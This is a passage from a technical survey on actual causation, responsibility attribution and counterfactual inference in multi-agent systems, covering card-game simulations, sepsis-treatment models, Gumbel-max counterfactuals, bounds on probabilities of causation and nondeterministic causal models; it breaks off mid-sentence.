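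Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's degree of responsibility is 1/2 whichever drink gets the antidote, because the cause and the contingency contain one action each. Even a bodyguard who knows that the assassin is watching, and that nothing will help, therefore has a degree of blame of 1/2. This counts against another possible defense of the definition, that being a cause is a low bar and that responsibility and blame are what matter.

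However, the new definition allows only actions as causes and contingencies, so we cannot hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If neither child reacts to the other, Suzy's and Billy's throws form a joint cause, and the definition no longer identifies Suzy's throw alone as the cause.

Which acts count as causes can also depend on what an agent remembers. Suppose a caretaker leaves the front door unlocked in the evening and the back door unlocked at night, and either is enough to let a burglar in. If the caretaker has forgotten about the front door by nightfall, the two mistakes form a joint cause. If the caretaker remembers, locking the front door would have changed the caretaker's information state at night. The back door then becomes part of the contingency, and only the first mistake is a cause. The caretaker's responsibility under the new measure is 1 in both cases,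 but it is hard to see why remembering the first mistake should stop the second from being a cause.

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, also argue that the Halpern-Pearl definition accepts too many causes, including switches, which change the route to an inevitable outcome without producing it. Like Triantafyllou and colleagues, they require the cause and the witness to be minimal together. They also allow a variable into the witness only if changing the candidate cause would not affect it. The assassin's choice of drink depends on the bodyguard's choice, so we cannot hold it fixed, and their definition does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause.

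But the assassin with two chances has the same equations as one of their switches, so under their definition the first dose did not cause the death either. To make it a cause, the model could distinguish between death from the first dose and death from a second. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that whether something is a switch or a genuine cause with a backup depends on the model, not the definition.

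### How often the definitions disagree

To see whether such cases are common, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In each round, the players bid for a prize of known value by playing one card each, and the team with the higher total wins it. One team consists of two agents with simple hand-written policies, one of which is to try to match the value of the prize. The opponents choose their cards partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched for the actions that caused the failure.

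With N = 6, the two agents take 12 actions in total. In at least half of the games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition included in causes two or more actions that should have been contingencies under the eligibility requirement, and the but-for test included three or more. Most games had at least 13 actual causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition, and in most games at least four of them failed the joint minimality requirement.

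When these violations were corrected, the largest total change in the two agents' degrees of responsibility in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the experiment assigned responsibility. The maximum possible is 200%, since each agent's degree can range from 0 to 1. The effect also depends on which requirement we enforce. With Chockler and Halpern's measure, correcting for joint minimality changed the result in only one of the 250 games.

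The degree of responsibility also depends on the method of averaging. In a demonstration game with five cards each, every player matches every prize and the game ends in a 0–0 draw. The new definition gives 19 pairs of a cause and a witness. The first agent could have won the game for the team by playing a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5 in the first round. The second agent could have done so by playing a 1, 2 or 3, but only if a later card, usually one of its own, had also changed. Applied to these pairs, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the first agent a degree of 1 and the second 1/2. The new measure, with all 19 pairs counted equally, gives about 0.32 and 0.61, which makes the second agent more responsible.

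The definitions often disagree in the experiment, but the results do not show which one is right. A "violation" is a failure to meet a requirement that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed themselves, and they did not test whether it matches people's judgments. Goofspiel may also produce unusually many violations, because playing a different card changes an agent's hand, and therefore its information state, in later rounds.

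Searching every combination of actions is too slow for larger problems. Triantafyllou and Radanovic developed a tree search that approximates the degrees of responsibility within a fixed amount of computation. In tests on three card games, it almost always did better than random or brute-force search.

### Effects that pass through other agents

We can ask how much of an action's effect came from other agents' reactions, rather than whether the action was a cause. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies this question with a simulation of sepsis treatment. An AI system recommends treatments for a patient in intensive care, and a clinician can override each recommendation. After a failed treatment, we might find that the patient would probably have recovered if the AI had recommended treatment E instead of C. But E may not be a better treatment, because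 recommending it might have helped only because the clinician would have overridden it with something else.

To measure the part of the effect that passes through the clinician, they compare three versions of events:

- In one, the AI recommends E, and everyone reacts to this.
- In another, which is what actually happened, the AI recommends C.
- In the third, the AI recommends C and later repeats its actual recommendations, but the clinician does whatever they would have done if the AI had recommended E.

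The clinician-specific effect is the probability of success in the third version minus the probability of success in the actual version, where that probability is 0 if the treatment failed. The clinician's actions come from a scenario in which the AI also reacts to the clinician, so the effect includes how the two agents influence each other over time.

An older method, path-specific effects, switches off some of the arrows in the causal graph and compares only two scenarios. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can give wrong results. One version always gives an effect of zero for a clinician who ignores the AI's recommendations and looks only at the patient, even though the AI's treatment changes the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. Another version can give a positive effect for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

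In the simulated treatments that failed, the search found 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The simulation also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6 out of 1, nearly 40% of these alternative AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. So most of the benefit of a different recommendation would often have come from the clinician's reaction. With complete trust, the clinician-specific effect was zero, as it should be, while the path-specific effect was still positive.

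These results depend on the noise terms, because the simulator provides only probabilities. The researchers assume that the possible values of each variable have an order, and that higher noise never leads to a lower value. The trends in the sepsis results were similar with five other randomly chosen sets of orders. But in a separate test with a known true model, the wrong order could cause large errors.

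### Dividing an effect between agents and surroundings

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the whole effect of an action into a part that passes through agents and a part that passes through the state of the world. Let a be the actual action and a′ the alternative. Write Y(x, r) for the expected outcome if the agent does x but everyone's later actions are those that would have followed r. The total effect of switching from a to a′ is then

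Y(a′, a′) − Y(a, a) = [Y(a, a′) − Y(a, a)] + [Y(a′, a′) − Y(a, a′)].

The first bracket changes only the later actions. The second keeps these new actions and changes the original one, so it measures the effect through the state. Measuring the state's part with everyone's later actions held at their actual values would be wrong, because the two parts would not always add up to the total.

In one simulated case, a clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this 0.82, about 0.37 (45.6%) comes from what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and about 0.45 (54.4%) from the change in the patient's condition.

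The formula also helps explain the antidote case. Let Y be 1 if the victim survives. Moving the antidote from the water to the wine has no total effect, because the victim dies either way. But the effect through the assassin is +1, since the assassin would have poisoned the water, where the antidote actually was. The effect through the state is −1, since the antidote would no longer have been in the water. The bodyguard's choice made no difference because these two effects cancel.

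But for the assassin with two chances, both parts of the decomposition are 0. If we remove the first dose, the assassin adds the second, and the victim dies whether or not we put the first dose back. Like the but-for test, the decomposition fails to identify the first dose as a cause, so it cannot replace a definition of actual cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part among the individual agents, counting the effect that passes through each group of agents as that group's total. They need it because the separate effects of the clinician and the AI do not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95% in the simulations. In the case above, the AI's reactions account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's later decisions for 19.1%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician should get only 73.5% of the blame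 if we cannot expect the clinician to have predicted the AI's reactions. Someone must judge separately what the clinician should have foreseen, because the decomposition does not determine it.

In another of their experiments, a language model acts as a planner and tells two other agents which objects to pick up and where to deliver them. The researchers force one of these agents to disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The planner reacts by sending that agent to a different destination. Yet the method attributes all of the agents' part of the effect to the agent that carried the object and none of it to the planner, because the planner cannot move anything itself. The method will never attribute any of this part to an agent that only gives orders, even if the others always obey it.

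## Inferring hidden circumstances from a record of events

The methods in the previous section all replay a run with something changed but the noise kept the same. That is easy in a simulation, where researchers can save the noise, but after a real accident an investigator usually has to infer the noise from the trajectory.

Many random draws may fit the trajectory, in which case we can at best calculate how probable each one is. This calculation depends on the equations, which probabilities alone do not determine.

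### Same probabilities, different answers

Suppose an animal runs onto the road, and a car can either swerve or brake. Each action leads to a crash half the time. The car swerves and crashes. Would it have crashed if it had braked?

On each occasion, the hidden noise determines whether the car would crash whatever it did, only if it swerved, only if it braked, or not at all. The three models below give these four cases different probabilities.

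| | One draw decides both | Opposite draws | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes either way | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Crashes only if it swerves | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Crashes only if it brakes | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Crashes neither way | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Probability that braking would also have led to a crash | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

In every model, swerving and braking each lead to a crash with probability 1/2. Since the car swerved and crashed, it would have crashed either way or only if it swerved. These two cases are equally likely in the model with separate draws, so the answer is 1/2. Each of the other two models allows only one of the cases, so the answer is 1 in one model and 0 in the other. We can get any answer in between by mixing the models.

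More test drives would not help, because a car cannot both swerve and brake on the same occasion. Swerving was also a but-for cause of the crash in the model with opposite draws, but not in the model where one draw decides both outcomes. The earlier example of faint and late signals raised the same problem for an agent's policy. Here the unknown equation describes the car and the road, so knowing every agent's policy would not settle the question.

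### The Gumbel-max model

Most research on counterfactuals in sequential decisions deals with this problem by choosing one kind of equation. The usual choice comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Triantafyllou and colleagues use it in their Goofspiel experiments. Each possible outcome j gets a score, and the outcome with the highest score happens:

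Y = argmax_j [ log P(Y = j | x) + g_j ].

Here x stands for the circumstances, including the action, and g_j is a separate random number for each outcome, drawn from a standard Gumbel distribution. (Drawing u between 0 and 1 and taking −log(−log u) gives one such number.) With this noise, each outcome has the highest score with exactly the probability the model gives it. To find out what would have happened under another action, we keep the values of g that fit what happened, recompute the scores with the new probabilities, and see which outcome has the highest score. In the swerving example the two actions have the same probabilities, so the scores don't change, and the car would certainly still have crashed.

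Oberst and Sontag justify the model with a property they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i happened, and a different action would have changed the probabilities from p to p′. Stability means that the outcome could not have been j instead if

p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j.

A different action can change the actual result to another only if it multiplies the other result's probability by a larger factor than the actual result's.

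The example has four possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under the actual action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under the alternative. Outcome 2 happened. A simple way to generate an outcome is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths match the probabilities, then see where a random draw lands. If we arrange the segments in numerical order, the same draw would have led to outcome 3 under the alternative action. If we swap outcomes 3 and 4, it would have led to outcome 4.

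Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 just as likely as before. Stability rules out outcome 3 but allows outcome 4, which the alternative makes much more likely. In the Gumbel-max model, the result would still have been outcome 2 with probability 0.77, and outcome 4 with probability 0.23.

If there are only two possible outcomes, stability is enough to determine the answer because it implies monotonicity, which means that an action that raises the overall risk of a crash never prevents one. Suppose swerving leads to a crash 50% of the time and braking 20%. Then whenever braking would lead to a crash, swerving would too. After a swerve and a crash, the probability that braking would also have led to a crash is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

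### Why choose this model?

No data can test the stability assumption, as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge, and it can be false. Suppose swerving fails when there is a car in the next lane, braking fails when the road is wet, and these two conditions are unrelated. Then the model with separate draws is correct, and braking might well have saved a car that swerved and crashed, even though the two actions are equally risky. Someone who knows this should add the traffic in the next lane and the road surface to the model instead of relying on a general rule about noise.

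Stability doesn't single out the Gumbel-max model either. Oberst and Sontag did not know of another model that satisfied it for every set of probabilities, but *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) cites later work that found alternatives. According to the same paper, the Gumbel-max model becomes unique if we also assume that outcomes result from adding independent noise of the same kind to a fixed score for each outcome. Like stability, this is an assumption about a mechanism that nobody can observe. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) identifies a special class of models in which experiments can verify stability, but in general it treats stability as an axiom.

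*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) proposes a family of models and chooses the one that does best on a measurable criterion, such as low variance in estimates of treatment effects. This makes sense for someone who needs stable estimates, but it is less helpful to an investigator, because a model with low variance is no more likely to be the true one.

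Oberst and Sontag present their method as a way to find cases for experts to review. They simulated 1,000 sepsis patients under a good treatment policy, then trained a new policy on the records with blood glucose and diabetes left out. The new policy was worse than the original, but standard evaluation methods rated it higher. Replaying the records with the Gumbel-max model gave equally optimistic results, but it also identified individual patients, 10% of the total, who had died but by the model's estimate would probably have lived under the new policy. The full chart for one of these patients showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

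### Bounds over many models

We can report the range of answers from all the models that fit the data instead of choosing one model. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), do this for the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without an action, given that both happened. They treat the probabilities of hidden cases like those in the table above as unknowns. The data give linear equations that the unknowns must satisfy, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest possible values of PN.

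Let x be the action, y the outcome, and x′ and y′ their absence. If nothing hidden affects both the choice of action and the outcome, then

max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y′|x′)] / P(y|x).

When swerving and braking each lead to a crash half the time, the bounds on PN are 0 and 1, so the data don't narrow it at all. If braking leads to a crash only 20% of the time, PN is between 0.6 and 1, so swerving was more likely than not a but-for cause, whichever model is right. The lower bound is above 1/2 whenever an action more than doubles the risk, a test courts have often used. Tian and Pearl call this test a conservative reading of "more probable than not", since PN could be higher than the lower bound.

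Combining different kinds of data can greatly narrow the range. In one invented example, a man dies after choosing to take a painkiller, and a court has two sets of figures.

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Patients who made their own choice (half took the drug) | 0.2% | 2.8% |

The experiment alone makes the drug look almost harmless, but it also shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. Among patients who made their own choice, half declined the drug and 2.8% of those died, which is also 1.4% of the total. These deaths therefore account for everyone who would die without the drug. None of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, so the probability that the drug killed this man is 1. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to make this point, but the same method could help whenever the people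 or agents who chose an action knew something the records leave out.

These bounds apply to actions and outcomes with two possible values. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends them to more than two values, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them using partial knowledge of which variables affect which.

### Bounds for sequences of decisions

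Sequences of decisions have far more hidden cases. In a Markov decision process, a single agent sees the whole state of the world at each step, and each hidden case must specify the next state for every combination of state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 10⁴⁰ cases, far too many for linear programming. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) proves that simple formulas give the bounds directly, using only the probabilities of the actual transition and the alternative.

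Without further assumptions, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. In Oberst and Sontag's example with four outcomes, the probabilities that the alternative action would have led to outcomes 2, 3 and 4 could each be anything from 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability and a monotonicity condition of their own, which requires that seeing an outcome happen cannot make it less likely under the alternative action, and that seeing a possible outcome not happen cannot make it more likely. These assumptions narrow the probability of outcome 2 to between 0.5 and 1, and that of outcome 4 to between 0 and 0.5.

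The Gumbel-max model can violate this monotonicity condition. In a small example from Lally and colleagues, the model raises the probability of a state from 0.60 to 0.65 after that state could have occurred but did not. But monotonicity is also an assumption about hidden mechanisms, and neither it nor stability can be tested with transition data. In Lally and colleagues' five simulated tasks, dropping both assumptions did not widen the bounds much on average. The largest increase was from 0.55 to 0.65, in a highly random grid-navigation task.

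The researchers also looked for the best alternative actions after an observed run. They compared a robust policy, which maximizes the worst-case result over all the allowed models, with a policy based on the Gumbel-max model. In the sepsis task, the worst-case value averaged 1,660 for the robust policy and −85 for the Gumbel-max policy. This comparison favours the robust policy because it optimizes the worst case. When the researchers sampled the allowed models at random, the Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better.

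All of this assumes that we know the transition probabilities, but an investigator often has to estimate them. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend the bounds to this case in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. In another grid task, they used observed runs to estimate how well a better policy would have done. The average bounds were 183 and 398 with probabilities estimated from 10,000 runs, 241 and 389 with a million runs, and 249 and 387 with the exact probabilities. The gap that remains with exact probabilities comes from not knowing the equations, so more data will never remove it.

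The 2026 paper also defines something close to an actual cause. A *minimal robust counterfactual intervention* changes as few of the agent's actions as possible while guaranteeing an expected result above a threshold in every allowed model. In one run, an agent on a grid walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most alternative paths, but it took two changes for most paths to reach the goal. The number of actions we count as responsible therefore depends on which alternative outcome we compare with the actual one. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed.

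Guaranteeing a better result is a demanding standard. If swerving and braking each lead to a crash half the time, braking would not have guaranteed an improvement, so no robust intervention exists, even though swerving may have caused the crash. The method is also limited to a single agent that sees everything, while agents in a team often see different parts of the situation.

### A crash with an unlogged signal

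When a model has only a few hidden variables, we can work out the probabilities by hand. For example, suppose the semi-autonomous car from Kerkhove and colleagues hits an obstacle. The log shows that the driver was distracted and that neither the driver nor the assistant braked, but it does not record whether the obstacle detector sent a signal.

The detector fails to signal 5% of the time. There is also a 10% chance that training left the assistant with a bad policy, one that ignores the detector. Let F = 1 mean that the detector failed and B = 1 that the policy is bad. Two of the car's equations become:

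- ODS := O ∧ ¬F (the detector signals if there is an obstacle and it has not failed)
- DA := HD ∧ (¬ODS ∨ B) (the assistant keeps driving if the driver does and there is no signal, or if it ignores signals)

The probability of a crash in this situation is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. Dividing the probability of each case that leads to a crash by this total gives the probability of that case given that a crash occurred.

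| Detector | Policy | Probability before | Probability after the crash | Is the detector's failure a but-for cause? | Is the assistant's failure to brake a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Good | 0.045 | 0.31 | Yes | Yes |
| Worked | Bad | 0.095 | 0.66 | It did not fail | Yes |
| Failed | Bad | 0.005 | 0.03 | No, the assistant would have ignored a signal | Yes |
| Worked | Good | 0.855 | 0 | No crash | No crash |

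The detector's failure is a but-for cause with probability 0.31, and the policy is the bad one with probability 0.69. The assistant's failure to brake is a but-for cause in every case. So the investigator can be certain that braking would have prevented the crash without knowing whether the manufacturer should fix the detector or the assistant.

Nobody can check afterwards whether the detector failed at that moment, but the assistant's policy still exists, and engineers can test it. If it brakes for a signal on the test track, the policy is good, and the detector must have failed. This inference holds only if the 10% is the chance of a permanent defect. If instead every assistant ignores 10% of signals at random, the probabilities after the crash are the same, but we learn nothing from a successful test about what happened on the road.

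This example avoids the problem of unknown equations, because an assistant that gets no signal always keeps driving. Now suppose the assistant also has its own camera and brakes at random, half the time without a signal and 90% of the time with one. The probability of a crash is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.12, and the probability that the detector failed, given a crash, is 0.21. If it did fail, the probability that a signal would have made the assistant brake is 0.8 under stability, 0.9 with separate draws, and anywhere from 0.8 to 1 if we assume nothing about the equations. So the probability that the detector's failure was a but-for cause of the crash is between 0.17 and 0.21.

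### Searching one context at a time

A long run with several agents has far too many possible contexts to list, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic sample them instead. They assume Gumbel-max equations and draw contexts at random from those that fit the trajectory. They then search each context for actual causes, using the definition of cause from the previous section, and calculate each agent's degree of responsibility. An agent's final score is its average over the M sampled contexts:

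d̄ᵢ = (1/M) Σ_m dᵢᵐ.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, this average uses what the investigator knows after the event.

The simplest way to sample a context that fits the recorded event is to draw noise repeatedly and discard any draw that produces a different event. A faster method works because, with Gumbel noise, the value of the highest score does not depend on which outcome has it. We can draw the highest score first, assign it to the outcome that happened, and then draw the other scores below it.

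For each context, a tree search looks for changes to the agents' actions that would have reversed the outcome. Each path through the tree picks a time step, an agent and a different action, then either stops or adds another change. Once a set of changes reverses the outcome, the search can skip larger sets that contain it, since those cannot be minimal. The search favors branches that have produced high degrees of responsibility or come close to reversing the outcome, but it still tries less explored ones. If a set later turns out not to be minimal, its contribution is removed from the scores that guide the rest of the search.

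Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested this on 50 lost games in each version of three team card games, with ten attempts per game, and searched only for sets of up to four changes. When the context was known, the search needed at most about 420,000 simulated moves to find the exact degrees of responsibility in Euchre with ten cards per player, while checking every possibility could take more than 10 billion. In Spades with ten cards, the search needed at most about 350,000 moves, compared with 6.2 billion for checking every possibility.

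They then repeated the test with unknown contexts, sampling ten for each game. They measured the error as the largest difference between any agent's estimated and true degrees of responsibility. In more than 75% of attempts, the error was at most 0.25 after no more than 500,000 moves in total. The best results were for Goofspiel with nine cards, where the error was at most 0.15 in 86% of attempts. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1 and could easily change which of two teammates seems more responsible.

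More computation would not remove this error. Suppose an agent's degree of responsibility is 1 in half of the contexts that fit the trajectory and 0 in the other half. Averaging over these contexts gives an estimate of 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whichever context is the real one. Sampling more contexts only brings the estimate closer to 0.5. Triantafyllou and Radanovic suggest that domain knowledge could help where the trajectory does not contain enough information.

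The tests also do not show what happens if the equations are wrong, because the researchers used Gumbel-max equations both to generate the games and to infer the noise. With real agents, the error could be larger.

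## Models in which the context does not settle the outcome

The methods in the previous section assume that a hidden draw settles both how each chance event turns out and how it would have turned out in other circumstances, so the investigator's only problem is not knowing the draw. But such a draw may not exist. For example, if nobody tosses a coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed.

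### Equations with several possible values

In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) removes the hidden draws and lets equations allow more than one outcome. An equation X = f_X(Pa_X) takes the values of X's parents, the variables that directly affect X, and returns a set of one or more possible values for X. If every set has exactly one member, the model is an ordinary structural causal model.

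Several outcomes may now be possible in the same context u. To describe a case, we therefore also need the state v, which lists the values that the endogenous variables actually took. A causal setting becomes (M, u, v), and we evaluate a counterfactual in three steps:

1. In each variable's equation, make the actual values of its parents lead only to the value the variable actually took. Leave the equation unchanged for all other parent values. Beckers calls the result the *actualized refinement*, M^(u,v).
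2. Make the intervention Y ← y in the refined model.
3. Find all the solutions in context u. The formula [Y ← y]φ ("φ would have happened") is true if φ holds in all of them. The formula ⟨Y ← y⟩φ ("φ might have happened") is true if φ holds in at least one.

Suppose a patient is certain to die without a treatment and may recover with it. The doctor doesn't give the treatment, and the patient dies. In an ordinary model, the context must specify whether the treatment would have worked. In Beckers's model, the patient might or might not have recovered with treatment, and no further fact settles which. Beckers's model therefore lacks the *uniqueness property* of ordinary models, that ⟨Y ← y⟩φ implies [Y ← y]φ, which means that whatever might have happened under an intervention would have happened.

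The probabilistic version gives each possible value a probability, and the refinement raises the probability of what actually happened to 1. For the car that swerved and crashed, the probability that braking would also have led to a crash is 1/2, the same as with separate hidden draws. If patients recover with probability p when treated and q when untreated, the probability that a patient would recover only with treatment is p(1 − q). These exact answers require the strong assumption that the model leaves out nothing else that affects the outcome. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) studies when data can determine such probabilities if the mechanisms are irreducibly random.

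### A coin that would have been tossed anyway

Ann and Ben are at a table where the dealer tosses a coin if anyone bets. Ann can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. The equations are:

- T := 1 if Ann or Ben bets, and 0 otherwise (the dealer tosses the coin)
- C ∈ {heads, tails} if T = 1, and C = none if T = 0 (how the coin lands)
- W := 1 if Ann bet on the side that C shows, and 0 otherwise (Ann wins)

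Suppose Ann bets on tails, Ben also bets, and the coin lands heads. If Ann had bet on heads, the dealer would still have tossed the coin, and in the refined model a toss gives heads, so she would certainly have won.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, uses three definitions to say what counts as a cause:

- **Counterfactual dependence:** Y = y depends on X = x in (M, u, v) if both are actually true and there is some other value x′ such that (M, u, v) ⊨ ⟨X ← x′⟩Y ≠ y.
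- **Structural simplification:** We simplify a model by deleting arrows from its graph. After we delete an arrow from Z to X, Z must no longer influence X even indirectly. The new equation for X returns every value that the old one could have returned for some value of Z. One causal setting is a simplification of another, with the same u and v, if its actualized refinement is a simplification of the other's.
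- **Actual cause:** X = x is an actual cause of Y = y in (M, u, v) if Y = y depends on X = x in some structural simplification of (M, u, v). The original model counts as one, with no arrows deleted.

Ann's bet on tails is a cause of her loss, because she would have won with heads. In the original model, it is not a cause of the coin landing heads, because Ben's bet was enough for the toss. Now delete the arrow from Ben's bet to the toss, so that the dealer tosses if Ann bets and may or may not toss if she doesn't. Without her bet there might have been no toss, so her bet is an actual cause of the heads. Ben's bet is too, by the same reasoning. If the model used a hidden draw for the coin, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition would count the two bets only as a joint cause.

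Deleting the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle likewise makes Suzy's throw a cause, and Billy's throw is still not one. Beckers bases the definition on how causal claims are used in learning how a system works, not on such results.

The "might" in Beckers's definition sets a low standard for causation. In an example from Barbero's *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, Bob can toss either of two coins. He tosses one and gets heads, but he might have got tails with the other. Under Beckers's definition, his choice of coin is therefore a cause of the heads, even if both coins are fair and the choice did not change the probability of heads.

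### Keeping the result or tossing again

Barbero's equations also allow several values, but an intervention has a different effect. Only variables that are not downstream of the change keep their actual values. Those downstream are determined again and can take any values the equations allow. The coin is downstream of Ann's bet because her bet can affect whether it is tossed. If she had bet on heads, the coin might therefore have landed tails, and she might still have lost.

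| Question | Hidden draw | Beckers | Barbero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bet on tails and the coin landed heads. Would she have won with heads? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| The coin landed heads. Would it have landed heads if someone had forced the dealer to toss it? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Nobody bet, so there was no toss. Would a toss have given heads? | Yes or no, but we don't know which | Perhaps | Perhaps |

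Beckers objects that Barbero's rule violates consistency, the principle that if X = x and φ are both true, then φ should be true under the supposition that X is x. Beckers also thinks that Barbero mistakes a prediction about another toss for a counterfactual about this one. Barbero replies that an intervention replaces the natural cause of the toss with an outside one, so the result need not be the same.

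Barbero also imagines that Switzerland tosses a coin to decide whether to declare war on Luxembourg, and the coin lands heads, which means peace. In Beckers's semantics, it is now true that a toss would have led to peace, but relying on this in the next dispute could lead to war, because the next toss could land tails. Barbero concludes that there may be two notions of counterfactual, a philosophical one and a practical one.

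Beckers's rule seems more suitable for investigating an accident. Under Barbero's rule, changing one early act makes every chance event downstream of it uncertain again, even those whose immediate circumstances stay the same. The investigator would then discard recorded facts about how those events turned out.

### When nobody recorded how the environment reacted

Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, model chance using the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. They split each event into an action chosen by the agent and a reaction determined by the environment. The investigator knows the actions but not the reactions.

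In one example, a robot sends a message from location 0 and then moves to locations 1, 2 and 3. Locations 1 and 2 are risky because moving to either can make the robot vulnerable to interference. The robot ends up vulnerable. Three of the four possible combinations of reactions to the two risky moves lead to this result.

In a fully known run, an action is a cause if it makes the effect true and the effect then stays true. An earlier action is also a cause if it helped make that possible. An action *certainly causes* an effect if it is a cause in every possible run that ends with the effect, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause in at least one. The move to location 1 certainly caused the vulnerability, since it either made the robot vulnerable or allowed it to move to location 2. The move to location 2 only possibly caused it. The message and the last move did not cause it in any run.

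If each risky move makes the robot vulnerable half the time, the move to location 2 was a cause with probability 1/3. We are uncertain only about what actually happened, so a complete log would settle the question, whichever view of counterfactuals is right.

### A graded measure of explanation

In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) propose a score called probabilistic causal impact (PCI) for models with random mechanisms. They point out that fixing the context in such models does not determine everything that happened.

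In the main example, a bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause, because the bank would also have rejected a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. But if we hold fixed that Alice did not fail a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the rejection, and her credit isn't.

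The Halpern-Pearl definition requires that holding at least one set of facts fixed reveals that the outcome depends on the candidate cause. PCI instead averages over many sets of fixed facts, with weights chosen by the analyst, and over alternative values of the candidate. For each combination, PCI tests whether the outcome would have persisted with the candidate unchanged and whether it would have changed with the candidate altered. A computer can estimate the average by sampling, without checking every set.

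PCI matched the Halpern-Pearl verdicts in all ten checks on a synthetic model. In the bank example, it ranked Alice's gender above her credit, but when Urbaniak and colleagues held no facts fixed, it ranked her credit higher. The main risk is that sampling misses a rare set of facts that reveals a dependence, or that many uninformative sets outweigh it. PCI still needs a model that generates counterfactuals, so it does not settle what the randomness in that model represents.

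### Is chance only an unknown context?

The argument for representing chance as an unknown context has three premises:

1. For any set of probabilities, there is a deterministic equation with a hidden variable that reproduces them.
2. The hidden variable stands for real details that nobody recorded.
3. Given those details, every counterfactual has exactly one answer.

If all three are true, a model with hidden draws loses nothing.

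For the car that can swerve or brake, the equation's hidden variable can represent which of the four earlier cases holds, such as crashing only if it swerves. Nobody disputes that we can construct such an equation, but researchers disagree about whether the variable describes anything real. Tian and Pearl say that it summarizes details like a patient's physiology and history. The statistician Philip Dawid denies that such details always exist, and concludes that counterfactuals are meaningless without them.

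Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid about the details but not the conclusion. Beckers requires every variable to represent a property of the world that we understand and know to exist, and argues that even some simple probabilistic models cannot be made deterministic with such variables alone. This doesn't require the world to be random, since the laws of physics might determine every outcome even if the relevant details do not divide neatly into variables with stable equations.

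Counterfactuals can be defined without assuming uniqueness, although Pearl thought they required a deterministic model. Beckers's semantics defines them this way, and Galhotra and Halpern independently reached an equivalent semantics in 2024. Assuming uniqueness also has a drawback, because an experimenter who gets two different results from the same intervention in the same context has to conclude that there was a mistake somewhere.

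A defender of hidden draws can answer that separate draws give the same probabilities as Beckers's semantics, and that other hidden-draw models can also represent connections between what would happen under different actions. For instance, if wet roads make both swerving and braking dangerous and the model omits the weather, the results of the two actions are not independent. Beckers accepts that the semantics applies only to models with no missing causes, which are hard to find outside human-built systems such as computer programs. The two approaches can also be combined. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) treats chance as one of several sources of variation in outcomes, and notes that epidemiologists were discussing random counterfactuals in the 1980s.

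Language models are a useful test because their hidden draws are real. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, but the computer gets its random numbers from a deterministic program, so an operator could log them. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, nevertheless recommends ignoring them. If the model gave output y to prompt x, the probability that it would have given y\* to a different prompt x\* is then simply

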